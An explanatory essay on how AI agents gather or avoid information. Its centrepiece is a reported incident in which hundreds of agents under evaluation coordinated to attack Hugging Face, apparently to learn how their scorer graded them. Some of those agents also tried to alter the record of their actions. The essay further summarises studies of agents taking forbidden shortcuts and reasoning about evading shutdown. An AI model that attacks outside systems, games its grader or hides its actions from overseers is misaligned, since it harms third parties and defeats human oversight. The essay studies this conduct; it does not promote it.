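A company can decide what its AI won't know, for example by keeping patents out of the training data. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs or search the web, also make their own choices about information. In July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked another company's computers, apparently to learn how a test would grade them. In controlled studies, however, agents often fail to ask for facts they plainly need.

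### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and submit a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

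*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. It reports that the agents usually had impossible tasks but soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway. The agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so another copy of the answer would have been little use to them, while knowing how the scorer worked might have helped them a great deal. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

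The researchers used AI to look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
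| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also classified about 60 percent of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 percent as mainly trying to find solutions or records of other attempts.

The course of events supports this reading. Agents had spent days trying to fool the scorer before the attack, and their interest in Hugging Face fell when they found nothing there that helped. The percentages are less reliable, because the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of them half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The two leading motives are also hard to separate, since an agent might want records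 of other attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

We can be fairly confident that wanting to understand the scorer helped drive the attack, but less confident about how many agents had this as their main motive. We also can't infer much about agents in general, because the researchers studied only those that had used the message board.

Some of the behaviour resembles broad knowledge-seeking. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. Other agents weighed the value of what they might learn against the risk of looking. One had prepared an experiment that could have revealed more about the scorer, but abandoned it because it thought the existing evidence was good enough and the experiment might spoil its own result.

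### Gathering more than the task needs

Controlled studies of excessive information gathering are hard to find. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), models that are now old could uncover hidden cells of information before making a choice. GPT-4o Mini uncovered many cells at high cost, GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered very few, and six other models behaved more like the human participants.

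We can also use a newer experiment to measure excess, though it wasn't designed for that. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked four models to decide whether to launch systems in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Before each decision, a model could inspect a safety report. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one earned nothing. The main results cover 300 scenarios, each run five times per model.

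Suppose that every problem would make the launch fail, and that the report would always reveal it. Reading the report saves 150 points whenever there is a problem, so it is worth 15 points on average if the chance of a problem is 10 percent, and 105 points if the chance is 70 percent. A model that only maximized expected points should therefore refuse to give up 30 or 60 points for a report when the chance is 10 percent.

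These bad trades made up about 13 percent of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 skipped the report in fewer than 4 percent of all its runs, so it must have taken the report in most of these scenarios. In those runs, it gave up more for information than its stated rewards justified. This isn't clearly a mistake, because a model might reasonably weigh harm to patients as well as points.

The other three models were more selective, but their choices did not match the value of the information. Raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 percent makes the report seven times as valuable, but it increased inspections only from 60 to 74 percent for GPT-5.5, from 60 to 81 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 40 to 53 percent for o3. The severity of the possible problem mattered much more. For example, o3 inspected 15 percent of the time when the problem would be negligible and 89 percent of the time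 when it would be serious.

An AI system can look at more material without learning more from it. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could predict the results of 250 attempts to train language models. The models answered both in a single step and as agents that could open files, run programs and, in one version, search the literature. Running them as agents cost 2 to 18 times as much and changed their forecasting score by at most 0.11. The researchers gave the models these tools to use, so the result doesn't show that they would have chosen to search so much on their own.

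### Stopping too early

There is much more evidence of agents gathering too little information. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gave models planning problems in which they had to ask for some of the facts. When given all the facts, the models solved the easy and medium problems almost perfectly. When they had to ask, even the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, began with an unworkable plan in 58 percent of tasks. Failing to find out facts lowered every model's performance more than difficulty in solving the problems did.

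Agents also settle on an option before trying the alternatives. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to hand work to one of two other agents, one better than the other. Across 30 runs, the models tended to stick with a partner they chose in the first few rounds, often the worse one. A standard algorithm that deliberately tries uncertain options usually settled on the better partner.

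Some agents act without finding out what their task is. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could have asked what the task was, but some carried on, even after noting that the description was missing.

The models do seem to intend to explore. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their written reasoning and generally acted on it. But how strongly they expressed this intention did not predict how much information they gained. This is also a reason for caution about the Hugging Face transcripts, which are better evidence of what the agents were trying to learn than of how well they went about learning it.

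### Choosing not to know

It is hard to find a study in which language models could choose to stay ignorant to gain an advantage, as the responders in Copenhagen could. Related work tests other skills. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tested models on a party game in which all players but one know a secret word. The informed players must identify the uninformed one without revealing the word, and the models played badly. The rules determine who knows the word, so no player can choose to stay ignorant.

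A model might also struggle to see why ignorance would help. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined the internals of three model families playing games with hidden information. The models' internal estimates of the hidden facts were more accurate than their stated ones, but influenced their moves less than beliefs written into the prompt did. A player that makes poor use of what it knows is unlikely to work out how an opponent would respond if it didn't know it.

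The Hugging Face incident nevertheless contains what looks like a real example of agents avoiding information for a rational reason. The agents thought the scorer would search the record of each agent's actions and fail any "poisoned" agent, their term for one that had seen its flag before earning it. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues mention that agents sometimes warned newcomers to avoid seeing the flags for their own tasks. Agents also advised one agent that hadn't yet seen its flag not to try a risky technique, because a failed attempt might reveal the flag.

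This was a local exception of the kind described earlier. The agents expected harm from what the scorer would find in the record, so they avoided a single string while searching widely for almost everything else. Those that had already seen their flags looked for ways to alter the record, just as the merchant might try to hide from the farmer what he had learned. Since the scorer didn't check the record, their caution gained them nothing. The researchers don't report how many agents avoided their flags, so we can't tell how common this was.

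The evidence is better on whether models avoid learning about harm, as many people did in the dictator experiments. Tafveez tested whether models would avoid learning about a problem if finding it created a duty to fix it. Part of the study used 50 scenarios and varied the price of the evidence and the consequences of finding a problem.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
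| Free, no duty to fix problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty and possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

When the researcher kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, free evidence was inspected 86 percent of the time by o3 and 96 percent by Sonnet 4.6. Most of their reluctance therefore came from the risk of losing the launch rather than from the duty itself. When inspecting the evidence meant losing 60 points, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspected it more often with a duty than without one, perhaps because the duty made checking seem like a required procedure.

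Another AI model classified the reasons the models gave for skipping the evidence and never found deliberate ignorance among them. This is weak evidence, because the models' explanations often didn't match what changed their decisions. The experiments that changed one condition at a time are more informative, and they suggest o3 may be an exception. In scenarios chosen because o3 had skipped the evidence, removing the duty led o3 to inspect it 64 percent of the time. The same change made no difference in any of GPT-5.5's 23 cases.

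### Tests of instrumental goals

Researchers have also tested language models for the intermediate goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. These tests mostly concern shutdown, resources and deception, so they provide only indirect evidence about the search for knowledge.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of training. The prompts come from the InstrumentalEval test and cover subjects such as evading shutdown, hacking and running copies of oneself. Another model judged whether each answer expressed the reasoning in question.

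The share that did was 25 percent after the model had learned from example answers and 38 percent after it had learned from preferences between answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. The share rose to 46 percent early in this stage but ended at 12 percent, so more training of this kind didn't steadily make the model more inclined to reason this way.

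Two judges agreed on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some prompts describe the behaviour in openly harmful terms, but the researchers found that this did not explain the overall pattern. More importantly, a model can write an argument for resisting shutdown without having any goal that shutdown would block.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) recorded agents' actions rather than their written statements. The study gave ten models office-like tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it.

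The researchers designed the tasks to answer the criticism that, in earlier tests, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test, or may simply play the part that a dramatic story suggests. They also cite a follow-up to widely reported shutdown experiments. The follow-up found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the models' apparent resistance to shutdown.

None of the seven tasks offers knowledge as a reward. The closest one lets the agent leave hidden notes for its later sessions, but that tests whether the agent keeps information rather than whether it seeks it.

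### Telling the explanations apart

An agent might gather information because it has worked out that this will help, because training rewarded similar behaviour, or because its instructions encouraged it. Researchers need to change one of these factors while holding the others fixed to tell them apart.

*Instrumental Choices* compared how often agents took permitted shortcuts when these would help with the task and when they would not. Agents took the useful shortcuts in about 8 percent of runs and the useless ones in less than 1 percent. Since both kinds were permitted, usefulness must have made the difference. We would expect this from an agent that reasons about its goal, although training could also have taught it to recognise useful shortcuts.

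Instructions also affected how often agents took the useful shortcut. Agents took it in only about 2 percent of runs when the rules forbade it. When the official route was blocked, reminding the two Gemini models of the policy reduced their use of the shortcut from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

The agents' search at Hugging Face was not part of their original instructions, which told each agent to use one particular weakness and warned that other methods would fail. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join for that reason. But a quarter of the 100 agents studied were following assignments from other agents, and may have taken these for instructions.

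Training is the hardest explanation to test. Alparslan and colleagues compared versions of one model on the same prompts and showed that training alone can change how a model responds. They didn't test whether the model had acquired a habit or had become better at judging what would help. Running a version of the *Instrumental Choices* comparison at each stage of training, with useful or useless information as the prize, could help separate the two.

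Training may also explain why agents ask too few questions. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests that developers usually train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, which discourages exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) observes that most agents have no steps set aside for resolving uncertainty, and proposes letting them explore before they receive a task. A reward for passing tests could lead agents to ask too few questions, because questions use up steps, and also to investigate the scorer when they are stuck on an impossible task, because they have little to lose. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet traced the attack to its origins in training.

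Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that OpenAI found agents had already been leaving notes for one another during training in May. The METR investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

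A simpler experiment would be to repeat the ExploitGym tasks and truthfully tell some of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If they submitted their flags and stopped searching, that would suggest they had been searching only to pass the test. If they kept searching, habit or some other goal would be a better explanation. Outside researchers can't run this experiment on the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access.
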